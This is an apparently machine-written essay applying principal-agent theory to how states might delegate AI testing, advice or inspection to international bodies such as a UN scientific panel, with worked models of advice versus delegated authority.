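# Principal-agent theory and the delegation of AI tasks to international technical bodies

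## What it means for states to delegate to a technical body

Principal-agent theory is a body of work in economics and political science about what happens when one party, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act for it. A homeowner who hires a plumber is a principal, and so is a group of states that sends inspectors to look for hidden weapons.

Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used treaties registered with the United Nations and found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often dispute settlement. Technical bodies are a narrower group of agents whose main asset is expertise, such as secretariats, scientific panels, inspectorates and testing networks. They are awkward agents because states turn to them for knowledge the states lack.

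### The grant and its terms

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to take it back. This is the definition most used for international organisations.

A principal must therefore be able both to grant authority and to revoke it. The US Congress can impeach a president, but that alone does not make it the president's principal, because Congress does not grant the office. Congress becomes a principal when it gives the president a task that it can later take back, such as designing environmental rules. Influence alone does not make someone a principal either. Campaign donors sway legislators, and a company may put heavy pressure on an inspectorate, but neither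 of them granted the authority in question. If nobody can revoke a grant of authority, it is no longer delegation but what Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, calls abdication.

Hawkins and colleagues hold that a contract always governs the relationship, even if it is unwritten. For an international body, the contract is usually a treaty or a resolution containing a mandate, which sets out what the body may do, for how long and under what conditions. For example, in Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify the destruction of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. It also created a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Both bodies could choose additional sites to inspect, including sites that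 no government had named.

Much of what states do together involves no grant of authority. Hawkins and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Keohane, define cooperation as mutual policy adjustment, in which each government changes what it does in view of what the others do. Leaders at a G7 summit may reach an agreement, and diplomats at a treaty conference may draft a text, but Bradley and Kelley point out in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) that their governments have given the gathering little or no authority in advance. Promises are not delegation either. The first seventy-one articles of the UN convention on migrant workers deal with what states owe those workers, and only the later articles, which establish a committee, involve delegation.

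Pooling lies between the two. States pool authority when they decide together by vote and accept the result even if they lose. In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), member states pool authority over matters of substance, which they decide in a conference by a two-thirds majority, and they delegate other work to a Technical Secretariat.

Bradley and Kelley count pooling, in which states make decisions together by vote, as a form of delegation, because a state that can be outvoted has given some authority to the group. Many scholars of the European Union treat pooling and delegation as separate. The distinction is useful for technical bodies. A government that loses a vote knows what happened because its delegate was in the room, but it has no delegate inside an inspection team or a laboratory.

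### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

The theory centres on that gap in information. In their review *Agency Theory*, Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) divide it by whether it arises before or after the contract. Before the contract, the principal does not know what sort of agent it is about to hire. This hidden knowledge leads to the problem economists call adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after the contract from hidden action, because the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does.

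A homeowner hiring a plumber to fix a burst pipe faces two problems. She cannot tell a good plumber from a bad one in advance, so she asks for references or looks for a certificate that would be hard to fake. She also cannot see whether he replaces the joint behind the wall or just tapes it over, and if the pipe leaks again in six months, the cause may be poor work or the pipe's age. She can watch him work, which takes her afternoon, or pay by results, which makes him bear the risk of things he does not control. Zhang and Papagiannidis report the usual advice, which is to pay for conduct when it is visible and results are noisy, and to pay for results when they are easy to measure. Neither approach suits a scientific panel well, because outsiders struggle to judge its work and a correct warning may take decades to confirm.

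The Iraq inspections show the same two problems between states. In late 2002 the US government wanted Security Council votes for the use of force, and to get them it needed the inspectors to report that Iraq was in breach. By then a successor to UNSCOM, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, was doing the work alongside the IAEA. Tierney quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account that some senior US officials thought Blix was holding findings back, and that some thought him a liar. Their doubts were about what kind of agent he was and what he was doing out of sight, and they had no cheap way to settle them. After the invasion, a US-run survey group with thousands of staff found no weapons of mass destruction, and Tierney concludes that the inspectors had been highly effective. Checking their work this way was expensive, since the survey group spent more in one year than the UN inspectorates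 had spent in twelve.

The suspicion was sometimes justified. Iraq had complained for years that the United States was using UNSCOM as cover for espionage, and in 1998 and 1999 credible evidence emerged that US intelligence officers had travelled with the inspectors and planted listening devices.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the cost of all this a definition that later writers still use:

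agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

The principal bears monitoring costs, such as the afternoon a homeowner spends watching a plumber or the expense of a second team of inspectors. The agent bears bonding costs, which it takes on to reassure the principal, as a plumber does by offering a guarantee. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent still makes some decisions differently from how the principal would have wanted. Hawkins and colleagues add that some loss is certain even with a sincere agent, since writing and supervising a contract takes effort. Delegation makes sense for a principal only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss.

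### From the firm to international organisations

Jensen and Meckling were writing about shareholders and managers. The economist Stephen Ross and the political scientist Barry Mitnick had each proposed a theory of agency in 1973, largely independently. Jensen and Meckling used the idea to explain why a manager who owns only part of a company runs it differently from a sole owner. They said the problem was general, citing universities, unions and government bureaus as examples, but left those cases to others.

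Political scientists first applied principal-agent theory to the US Congress, whose members delegate work to committees and federal agencies. Pollack (1995) then applied it to the European Community in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?*. Scholars of the Community disagreed about whether the Commission, the Court of Justice and the Parliament had any influence of their own. Neofunctionalists said they did, while intergovernmentalists said the member states remained in charge. In the published version, *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda-Setting in the European Community* (1997), Pollack treated this influence as a matter of degree and asked under what conditions an agent can act on its own preferences.

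Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, reports that the principal-agent model had predicted the tasks of the Commission and the Court very well but had failed almost completely for the Parliament. Governments had kept giving the Parliament more power because they were concerned about democratic legitimacy, which is not a task that an agent performs for a principal.

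*Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) applied principal-agent theory to environmental reform at the World Bank, and a 2006 volume introduced by Hawkins and colleagues extended it to a range of other organisations. The volume's editors concluded that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one. Some doubt that the model still suits a world of networks and shared governance. *Use and limitations of the principal-agent model in studying the European Union* (Delreux and Adriaensen, 2017) defends it, provided the researcher first identifies the principal and the agent.

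### Who the principal is

The principal of an international body is almost never a single state. Tierney distinguishes collective principals from multiple principals, which people often confuse. A collective principal is a group that has one contract with the agent and whose members must agree before it can instruct or correct that agent. Multiple principals each have their own contract with the agent. The European Commission has multiple principals because it answers to both the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and either can act against it without the other's consent. The UN weapons inspectors had a collective principal, the Security Council.

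The voting rule determines which members can decide for the group. The Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. NATO's council needs unanimity. The World Bank's board needs only a majority of shares, which as few as eight of the 181 member states that Tierney counted could provide.

In Iraq, the rule let UNSCOM act over the objections of individual Council members. UNSCOM set up its own unit to analyse intelligence, though the United States objected, and in 1995 it set up another to uncover concealment, though Russia objected. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. UNSCOM changed nothing in response to such complaints, because one or two members could not instruct it on the Council's behalf, and the Council could not agree on an instruction.

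Hawkins and colleagues, Tierney among them, had earlier made nearly the opposite point about the same inspectors, saying that constant pressure from the United States and others left them little autonomy, meaning little room for choice in practice. The later account is more convincing because it follows particular disputes and shows that the inspectors did not change course, while the earlier one uses them only as a passing illustration. But the listening devices complicate the later account, since a powerful member of a collective principal may benefit from an agent without ever instructing it.

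The group of states is itself only one link in a delegation chain, a sequence of grants in which each agent becomes the principal of the next. Here is the chain for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), in a country with an elected parliament:

voters → parliament → government → UN General Assembly → the 40 members of the UN Panel → the Panel's working groups

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, sets out the last links in the chain. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, the Assembly appoints them for three years, and the Panel may form working groups as needed. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, as one collective principal. No single government can dismiss a Panel member, and voters are even further removed from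 the Panel. In countries without competitive elections, the chain in effect starts with the government. Both information problems can recur at every link, so a mandate has many chances in a long chain to drift from what the people at the start wanted.

### What states can hand over

Some delegated tasks carry much more authority than others. Bradley and Kelley sort the authority states grant into eight types, listed here roughly from least to most authority, with redelegation last because it can accompany any of the others.

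| Type of authority | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | Gather information, assess it, perhaps recommend | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Agenda-setting | Formally put proposals before decision-makers, or keep them off the table | European Commission's sole right to initiate EU legislation |
| Policy implementation | Spend money and run agreed programmes | World Bank, World Health Organization |
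| Monitoring and enforcement | Check whether states keep their commitments, and sometimes penalise those that do not | IAEA and OPCW for monitoring, Security Council for sanctions |
| Regulatory | Fill gaps in existing obligations or interpret them | World Trade Organization's binding interpretations of its agreements |
| Adjudicative | Decide disputes | International Court of Justice |
| Legislative | Amend treaties or issue binding directives | Security Council resolutions on peace and security |
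| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | UN agencies that subcontract to charities |

The order is only rough, because Bradley and Kelley also measure the extent of a delegation by its legal effect and by the body's independence from the states that created it. Legal effect depends on whether the body's decisions bind states and whether anyone can enforce them. Binding decisions may still go unenforced. For example, judgments of the International Court of Justice are binding, but when Bradley and Kelley wrote, the Security Council had never enforced one.

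The table groups monitoring with enforcement, but for technical bodies the important distinction is between the two. Tierney notes that the inspectors in Iraq had authority to monitor but not to enforce, and that their findings still made going to war politically easier or harder. Advice can also have influence without enforcement power. The food standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, are not binding in themselves. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, however, a state that wants stricter rules must produce scientific evidence for them, and the European Union lost a case over hormone-treated beef on that point. Bradley and Kelley do not count a body's informal power to draw attention to an issue as delegated authority, since nobody deliberately granted it, but a scientific panel may still have a good deal of that power.

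The UN Panel belongs in the first row because its mandate is to assess existing research and issue reports that the UN General Assembly wants to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government institutes that test AI systems, is close to plain cooperation, because its members work together on testing without giving a common body authority over them. Proposals for an international AI agency would delegate much more authority, and the most ambitious would give the agency the power to inspect, as the IAEA does, and to enforce its findings.

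## Why states delegate

The UN Panel, the Network and the proposed AI agency involve very different amounts of authority, so an account of why states delegate should also explain why they sometimes delegate so little. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, assume that states pursue their own ends and ask what a formal organisation adds. They point to centralisation, which means a stable organisation with an administrative staff, and independence, which means authority to act with some autonomy, and often neutrally, in a defined area. Centralisation mostly saves effort, since one laboratory can do the work of fifty. Independence can give states an answer that none of them wrote, which they could not produce themselves with any amount of effort.

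At least seven arguments for delegation rest on one or both of these properties. They do not all support delegating to the same kind of agent, and Bradley and Kelley warn that an argument for delegating one type of authority may not apply to another.

### Expertise and economies of scale

One argument for delegation is that states can split the cost of knowledge that is expensive to produce but cheap to share. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments set up in 1975, runs supercomputers and a global forecasting model and sends the results to its members' national weather services. The argument assumes that most of the cost is fixed and that members need roughly the same thing. It would be hard to defend if states with little capacity of their own were no keener on sharing than the rest, or if members paid for full duplicates and ignored the common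 product. Even the Centre fits the argument imperfectly, because Britain and Germany also run their own global models.

Testing AI has high fixed costs. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests. Newer tests, which put an AI system to work in a simulated environment, cost more than question sets, and few organisations have invested enough to build them.

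Most states also lack the means to do this work alone. The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

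Besides staff and computers, testers need access to the models. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the Panel reports that government experts mostly see whatever test data the developers choose to share. One promising method is to train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can check such a detector on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual. A shared body would face the same obstacle unless the developers' home governments made them grant access.

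Governments that host the leading AI developers have the least to gain from sharing a testing laboratory. Suppose that reliable test results are worth 10 units a year to a typical country and that a laboratory costs 100 a year to run. No typical country would build one alone, but fifty of them could split the cost at 2 each, for a net gain of 8. A country that hosts the leading developers might value the results at several hundred units, so it would already have its own laboratory. A shared one would add perhaps 5 units of value by testing in more languages. If members paid according to the UN's regular budget scale, the United States would owe 22 units a year for that benefit.

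The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The states that most want a shared body cannot supply the model access it needs, and the states that could provide that access already have much of what the body would produce. Hawkins and colleagues also expect delegation to become less likely when an organisation's voting rules do not match the distribution of power among its members. In the UN General Assembly, for example, the two countries with 90% of that computing power have two votes out of 193.

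### Spillovers between countries

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil reached beaches in Britain and France. The ship sailed under the Liberian flag, so Liberia was responsible for its safety rules but did not have to clean up the oil. Governments afterward asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency for safety at sea, to set environmental standards as well. The spillover argument for delegation assumes that harm crosses borders, that the government best placed to prevent it bears little of it, and that separate national rules leave gaps or conflict.

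In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that regulation can control cross-border effects only if it reaches as far as those effects do. They first proposed a new International Artificial Intelligence Organization, but by 2020 they accepted that an existing body might take on the role instead.

AI meets the premises fairly well. The United Nations report notes that developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot monitor its use or step in when someone misuses it. It also describes the global South as disproportionately exposed to misuse, and says that some countries have passed AI laws that contradict each other.

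But spillovers only explain why states coordinate, not why they would hand the work to an agent. States coordinate through the IMO, for example, but delegate very little to it. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) estimated the authority of 72 international organisations as of 2010. The IMO was in the top tenth for pooling because its member states decide by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support to committees of governments. To speed things up, the members changed their own procedure instead of empowering the staff. Since 1972, a state that does not object to a new rule in time has counted as accepting it.

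The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a poor example for arguing that spillovers justify a strong AI agency. If states can manage oil pollution by voting among themselves, the case for delegating to an agent has to rest on something else, such as the need for someone to check compliance.

### Deadlock and disputes

States may all prefer some agreement to none and still fail to settle on one. Suppose three countries are choosing a common approach to advanced AI models:

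| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Licensing | Testing | Reporting |
| Country B | Testing | Reporting | Licensing |
| Country C | Reporting | Licensing | Testing |

Licensing beats testing by two votes to one, testing beats reporting, and reporting beats licensing. Whatever the countries choose, a majority will want to replace it. An agent with the right to set the order of votes can end the cycle. If it puts licensing against testing first, then the winner against reporting, reporting wins. A different order would produce a different winner, so the agent gains power over the outcome.

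The argument assumes that many bargains are possible and that states would accept someone else's agenda to get one. The Andean Community, a group of South American states with a broad economic and social programme, fits this well. Its General Secretariat drafts legislation and prepares the budget, while member governments keep their vetoes over the final decision. Hooghe and Marks found the same pattern across their 72 organisations. Members of those with a broader remit delegate more but are less willing to accept being outvoted. An organisation would count against the argument if it had a wide and contested agenda but its members gave its secretariat no role in shaping it. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation comes close, since it deals with trade as well as technical cooperation and scores zero on delegation.

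UN members are not voting on binding rules for AI, so there is no voting cycle for an agent to break, even though the AI agenda is broad. This argument for delegation would start to apply if members began negotiating a common standard.

States delegate disputes later, once they have obligations to disagree about. When one country's transmitters interfere with another's and the two cannot settle the matter, they can turn to the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union, whose members do not represent their governments. The premises for delegating here are that both sides are bound by the same rules, disagree honestly about the facts or what the rules mean, and would rather lose a case than keep quarrelling. If governments routinely ignored rulings against them, the last premise would be false. States have taken on few binding obligations towards each other on AI,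 so there is little to judge yet. Koremenos found that states often send disputes to existing tribunals, so even a future AI treaty might not need its own court.

Koremenos also found that states delegate to outside bodies more often when an agreement has many diverse parties. This seems to contradict Hawkins and colleagues, who expect delegation to become less likely as states' preferences diverge. Both may be right, because her data contain only agreements that states managed to reach. Diversity may prevent many agreements and still make an outside agent more useful in those that are reached. For AI, the first effect probably matters more now.

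### Credible promises and policies that last

A government may want others to believe a promise that it will later be tempted to break. Most states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections partly for this reason, so that their neighbours do not have to take their word for it. Ginsburg's *International Delegation and State Disaggregation* explains why an international body can be more convincing than a domestic one. A party that keeps winning elections can eventually fill its country's courts and regulators with its own people, but hardly any government can do the same to an international agency.

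As evidence, Ginsburg cites the economist Stefan Voigt, who found that countries belonging to more international organisations have better risk ratings. This is only suggestive, because countries with good reputations may join more organisations. Stronger evidence would be a change in outsiders' expectations after a state accepted inspection. If their expectations did not change, the argument would fail. Ginsburg also makes clear that the agent is credible because the government cannot easily control it, so a state that gains more credibility should expect higher agency costs.

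The problem arises with AI. The United Nations report notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models they consider too risky, but that they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The US and Chinese governments would likewise struggle to believe each other's promises of restraint. This changes the earlier calculation about who gains from a shared body. Neither country can find out what is happening inside the other's companies by building a domestic laboratory, however much it spends. A trusted body with access to both countries' companies could provide that information, but only if both governments wanted to make such promises.

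Lock-in works similarly, except that the promise is meant to bind the next government. The states that founded the European Central Bank wrote its independence and its goal of stable prices into a treaty that they can change only unanimously. A government has reason to do this if it expects to lose office, expects its successors to disagree with it, and can make leaving difficult. If governments that felt secure in power bound their successors just as often, lock-in would not explain the practice. Ginsburg and his co-authors found some support for the argument in national constitutions. New democracies were more willing than established democracies or autocracies to leave lawmaking to the international community, for example by writing treaties into their constitutions.

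States may be able to leave international bodies too easily for this to work reliably. Indonesia left the UN in 1965 and rejoined about fifteen months later, and the United States has withdrawn from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Ginsburg contrasts this with American regulators, saying that the United States has abolished only one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1995. But Congress had already closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985, so the contrast is weaker than he suggests. He also notes that exit is hardest from bodies such as the World Trade Organization, where a country that leaves loses benefits in many sectors at once.

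No AI body can bind its members that way. The UN Panel was created by a General Assembly resolution, and it makes no policy that a later government would want to undo. A government that expects AI to change radically within a few years may not want to lock in any policy.

### Neutrality for unwelcome decisions

Some findings are easier to accept from a body that does not belong to one side. In 2018 the members of the OPCW voted to let its secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2020 its investigators attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force. Critics could have dismissed the same conclusion more easily if it had come from American intelligence.

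Delegating an investigation to a neutral body makes the findings more credible only if the audience trusts that body more than it trusts any interested state. If governments reacted along alliance lines no matter who investigated, neutrality would add little. Syria and Russia rejected the findings of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on chemical attacks in Syria, which is some evidence against the value of neutrality, though a neutral finding may matter most to governments that have not taken sides.

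The UN Panel has some of the features that neutrality requires. Its 40 members include two scientists from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, all serving in a personal capacity, and the Panel had full discretion over what went into its report. The Panel concluded that assurance about the safety of AI models depends largely on the goodwill of the companies that build them. A government whose own companies compete with those developers would have sounded self-interested saying the same. However, not everyone accepts the Panel as neutral, since the United States has objected to it.

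### Imitation, show and delay

All the arguments so far assume that governments create a body because they expect it to do a job. Some social scientists doubt this. Governments may instead copy whatever form has become the accepted response to a type of problem. Erdélyi and Goldsmith mention world polity theory, a school in sociology which holds that global models shape what individual states do.

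The history of AI bodies offers some support for the view that governments copy existing institutions. France and Canada first called their joint initiative the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, echoing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and later renamed it the Global Partnership on AI. The UN Panel's brief to inform policy without prescribing it is also close to the climate panel's. But the two panels follow different procedures. The climate panel takes several years over each major assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The UN Panel plans to update its report through the year, and its members controlled the text. Imitation may explain where the designers started, but the faster pace of AI seems to explain these changes better.

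Governments may also delegate for show. A body created to give the impression of action would probably receive much attention at its launch but little money, staff or use afterwards. The secretariat of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation seems to fit this pattern. Hooghe and Marks quote an observer who wrote that it barely performs even the modest role its charter gives it. In AI, Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn of merely formal or symbolic rules that do not change behaviour.

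A body set up for show and one set up to give honest advice can look identical when they are founded. Both cost little, and neither can compel anyone. The differences appear later, for example in whether governments answer the body's questions and change any decisions because of its findings. The UN Panel published its first report only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell which kind it is.

Delay is harder to rule out because waiting for evidence is often reasonable. The United Nations report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may receive it too late. A government that would prefer not to act can exploit this by asking for another study. The sign of this is that it postpones a measure until a report appears and then asks for another. The European Union, at least, is not waiting for the Panel, since it will require providers of high-risk AI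 systems to report serious incidents.

States may also delegate for domestic political reasons. In 1920 the US Supreme Court let the federal government regulate the hunting of migratory birds under a treaty, after a lower court had ruled that Congress could not do so by ordinary law. Ginsburg uses the case to show how leaders can use international agreements to avoid domestic limits.

Informal bodies may serve the same purpose. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, give a functional explanation, that states choose such bodies when they want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers the evidence for such explanations weak. Using data on formal and informal organisations created since 1950, he argues that informality often protects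 the freedom of independent bureaucrats in powerful states and helps politicians get around domestic opponents.

Both accounts fit the Network, which has no founding treaty. Vabulas and Snidal's account suggests that the members will move to a more formal arrangement once they want enforcement, while Roger's suggests that officials in the institutes of the most powerful members may resist that move even when it would improve the testing.

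### Which reasons call for powers

The functional arguments differ in how much authority they require:

| Reason | What the agent would need | Form it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and scale | Staff and computers, plus model access if it is to run tests | Advisory panel, or a shared laboratory if host states allow access |
| Spillovers | Little, if states vote on the rules themselves | Regular conference with a small secretariat |
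| Deadlock | The right to draft proposals and order votes | Secretariat that sets the agenda |
| Disputes | The right to decide cases | Existing court or tribunal |
| Credible promises | Access to things states would rather hide | Inspectorate |
| Lock-in | Decisions that survive a change of government | Treaty body with binding powers |
| Neutrality | A reputation for belonging to no side | Advisory panel, or investigators if the facts are secret |

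Of the functional reasons for delegating, only the need for expertise and the need for neutrality explain why states would create a purely advisory body, and both apply to AI now. The UN Panel is roughly the kind of body these needs would lead states to create. It places little burden on the leading AI states because it cannot demand access to anything. But states would create much the same body if they were copying existing institutions or only wanted to be seen to act, so the Panel's existence is weak evidence for the functional account.

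The case for giving an international body powers depends mainly on credible promises. The United States or China might open its companies to inspectors in return for being able to check on the other. Better expertise would not be enough to persuade either, because each can already test its own companies' models. If Hawkins and colleagues are right about voting rules, the two would also want more control over the inspectors than one vote each in the General Assembly would give them. The World Bank, whose largest shareholders have the most votes, is a precedent.

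## Advice or authority: how much discretion to give

Once states decide to use a technical body, they must choose how much discretion to give it, meaning how much room for choice they deliberately leave it. They can ask for advice and keep the decision, or hand over the decision, with or without limits.

Political scientists usually start from the ally principle, which holds that principals give more discretion to agents who share their preferences. Palus and Yackee (2017) explain in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy* that, in American politics, this implies that legislators will give more discretion to an agency whose leaders belong to their own party. Palus and Yackee's own research on US agencies challenges that view. Principals are also expected to give more discretion when they are less certain what the right policy is. Both ideas follow from a standard economic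 model, which can also be used to compare advice with authority.

### A worked example

Suppose states must set a safety standard for AI models on a scale from 0, the laxest they could turn out to want, to 1, the strictest. The right standard, t, depends on technical facts the states do not know, and they consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If they end up with a standard y, their loss is (y − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. An expert body knows t but would prefer t + 0.2, perhaps because its staff worry more about accidents than about costs. The states know the size of this bias.

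If the states decide alone, their best guess is 0.5. The average of (0.5 − t)² over all values of t is 1/12, so their expected loss is 0.083.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied expert advice that the listener cannot verify. If the states believed exact figures, the body would report a figure 0.2 too high, so exact figures are not credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that the body can in effect reveal only which of several ranges t falls in.

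With a bias of 0.2 there can be two ranges, low and high, which meet at a boundary c. The states respond to a report of "low" by choosing the middle of the low range, c/2, and to a report of "high" by choosing (1 + c)/2. The body reports honestly on both sides of the boundary only if it is indifferent between these two standards when t is exactly c. The standard it would like in that case, c + 0.2, must therefore lie halfway between them:

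c + 0.2 = (1 + 2c) / 4, which gives c = 0.1

The states therefore choose either 0.05 or 0.55. A range of width w adds w³/12 to their expected loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. The improvement is modest because the body reports "high" nine times out of ten. More ranges would convey more information, but they do not fit, because each range must be wider than the one below it by 0.8, which is four times the bias. This follows from the general formula in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky 2024).

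If the states let the body decide, it always sets the standard at t + 0.2, and the states' loss is 0.2², or 0.040. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Delegation produces a constant error but uses everything the expert knows, most of which is lost when the expert only gives advice.

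The states can do better still by setting a ceiling, an idea that goes back to Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation*. Suppose the body may choose any standard up to 0.8. When t is below 0.6, it chooses the standard it prefers, and the error is 0.2. When t is higher, it chooses 0.8, which is the middle of the remaining range and therefore right on average. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4³/12, or 0.029. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the general rule for this case. The best ceiling is 1 minus the bias, but once the bias reaches 0.5, the states do best to fix the standard themselves.

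The states' expected losses at different levels of bias are:

| Bias | States decide alone | Unverifiable advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full delegation beats an unaided decision until the square of the bias reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. Advice conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, as Krishna and Morgan (2004) note in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*. Between those two values, states would ignore the body's advice but still gain by letting it decide.

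The ceiling falls from 0.9 at a bias of 0.1 to 0.7 at a bias of 0.3, consistent with the ally principle. Greater uncertainty, however, favors more discretion. If the right standard could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the states' loss from deciding alone would rise to 0.333, while their loss from full delegation would stay at 0.040. Similarly, in Laussel and Long (2019), voters who set limits on a politician allow more discretion when they know less about the world, but less when they know less about the politician's bias. States have no record from which to judge a new AI body's bias, so by this reasoning they should keep its initial limits tight.

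The principle does not always hold. Anesi and Seidmann show that when t can take only a few values, a slightly more biased agent often gets a different set of options rather than a smaller one. States would still prefer to appoint the less biased agent. A simple ceiling is not always best either, though *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that letting the agent choose freely within a range is optimal when its preferences are close enough to the principal's.

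### What the numbers mean for a panel and an agency

The UN Panel only advises. If its advice worked as it does in the model, and its bias were 0.2, states could more than halve their loss by giving it authority up to a ceiling. For an agency that decides, the ceiling would be a set of legal limits on its powers.

States might prefer to let an agency decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agency that expects a veto has reason to propose what states will accept, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

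Delegation also helps only if states leave the agency's decisions alone. When the agency in the example sets a standard of 0.5, states can work out that the right one was 0.3, and they will be tempted to change it. If they did so every time, the agency would stop choosing t + 0.2, and states would learn no more from its decisions than from its advice. This need for restraint is hard to reconcile with the definition of delegation as a grant that states can take back. A collective principal that struggles to agree has an advantage here, because it will also struggle to overrule its agent.

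Advice can have the same effect as authority when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a company may release an AI model. Suppose a model's safety could be anywhere from 0 to 1. States want to approve models that score above 0.5, while an expert body that is friendlier to developers wants to approve those above 0.3. When the body recommends approval, the average score is 0.65, so states that know nothing else will follow its advice. When it recommends refusal, the average is 0.15, so they will follow that advice too, and the outcome is the same as if the body had decided. *Accept or Reject* reaches this result for principals with no information of their own, and also finds that a more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

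In such a case the adviser has what Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A panel with no formal power could still settle some decisions for governments that cannot assess AI models themselves. Governments with their own strong testing institutes would be freer to disagree with it.

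### Where the assumptions fail

Unlike the advice in the model, much of a scientific panel's advice can be checked by others. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an expert can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the body in the example can either prove what t is or stay silent. It always wants a stricter standard than the states do, so the states can treat silence as a sign that t is low. A body with evidence for a high t will therefore publish it. The states then infer an even lower t from silence, so a body with evidence for a middling t publishes too, and so on down the scale. The states eventually learn t exactly and lose nothing, which is better than any form of delegation in the table.

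A panel that assesses published research is closer to disclosing verifiable evidence than to cheap talk, which is a good argument for giving it no powers. But this argument holds only if states know that the evidence exists. If a panel says nothing about a risk because developers have not shared their test results, states can infer little about the risk from its silence. A summary judgement about how worried to be is also harder to check than the studies behind it.

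The example also treats the expert as fully informed, and an expert who knows less can be more useful. Suppose the body can find out only whether t is above or below 0.5. If it reports honestly, states will choose 0.25 when t is in the lower half and 0.75 when t is in the upper half. The body has no reason to lie in either case. When t is in the lower half, it would like 0.45 on average, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, and when t is in the upper half, it prefers 0.75. The states' loss falls to 0.021, about a third of what it was with a fully informed adviser. *Advice and Competence* (2025) finds more generally that leaders sometimes prefer advisers of limited competence, because they face a trade-off between getting advice more often and getting more informative advice. Designing an AI panel this way would be risky, since its members would have to stay ignorant of details that might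 matter for something else.

Advisers who report repeatedly also have a reputation to protect. A panel loses influence if events show that it exaggerated, so a biased panel behaves as if its bias were smaller. Reputation is a better check on a forecast of next year's test scores than on a warning about a rare catastrophe. But concern for reputation can make advice worse, because a scientist may hold back a surprising result for fear of looking incompetent. A panel whose members worry about this may be too cautious when the evidence is most unusual.

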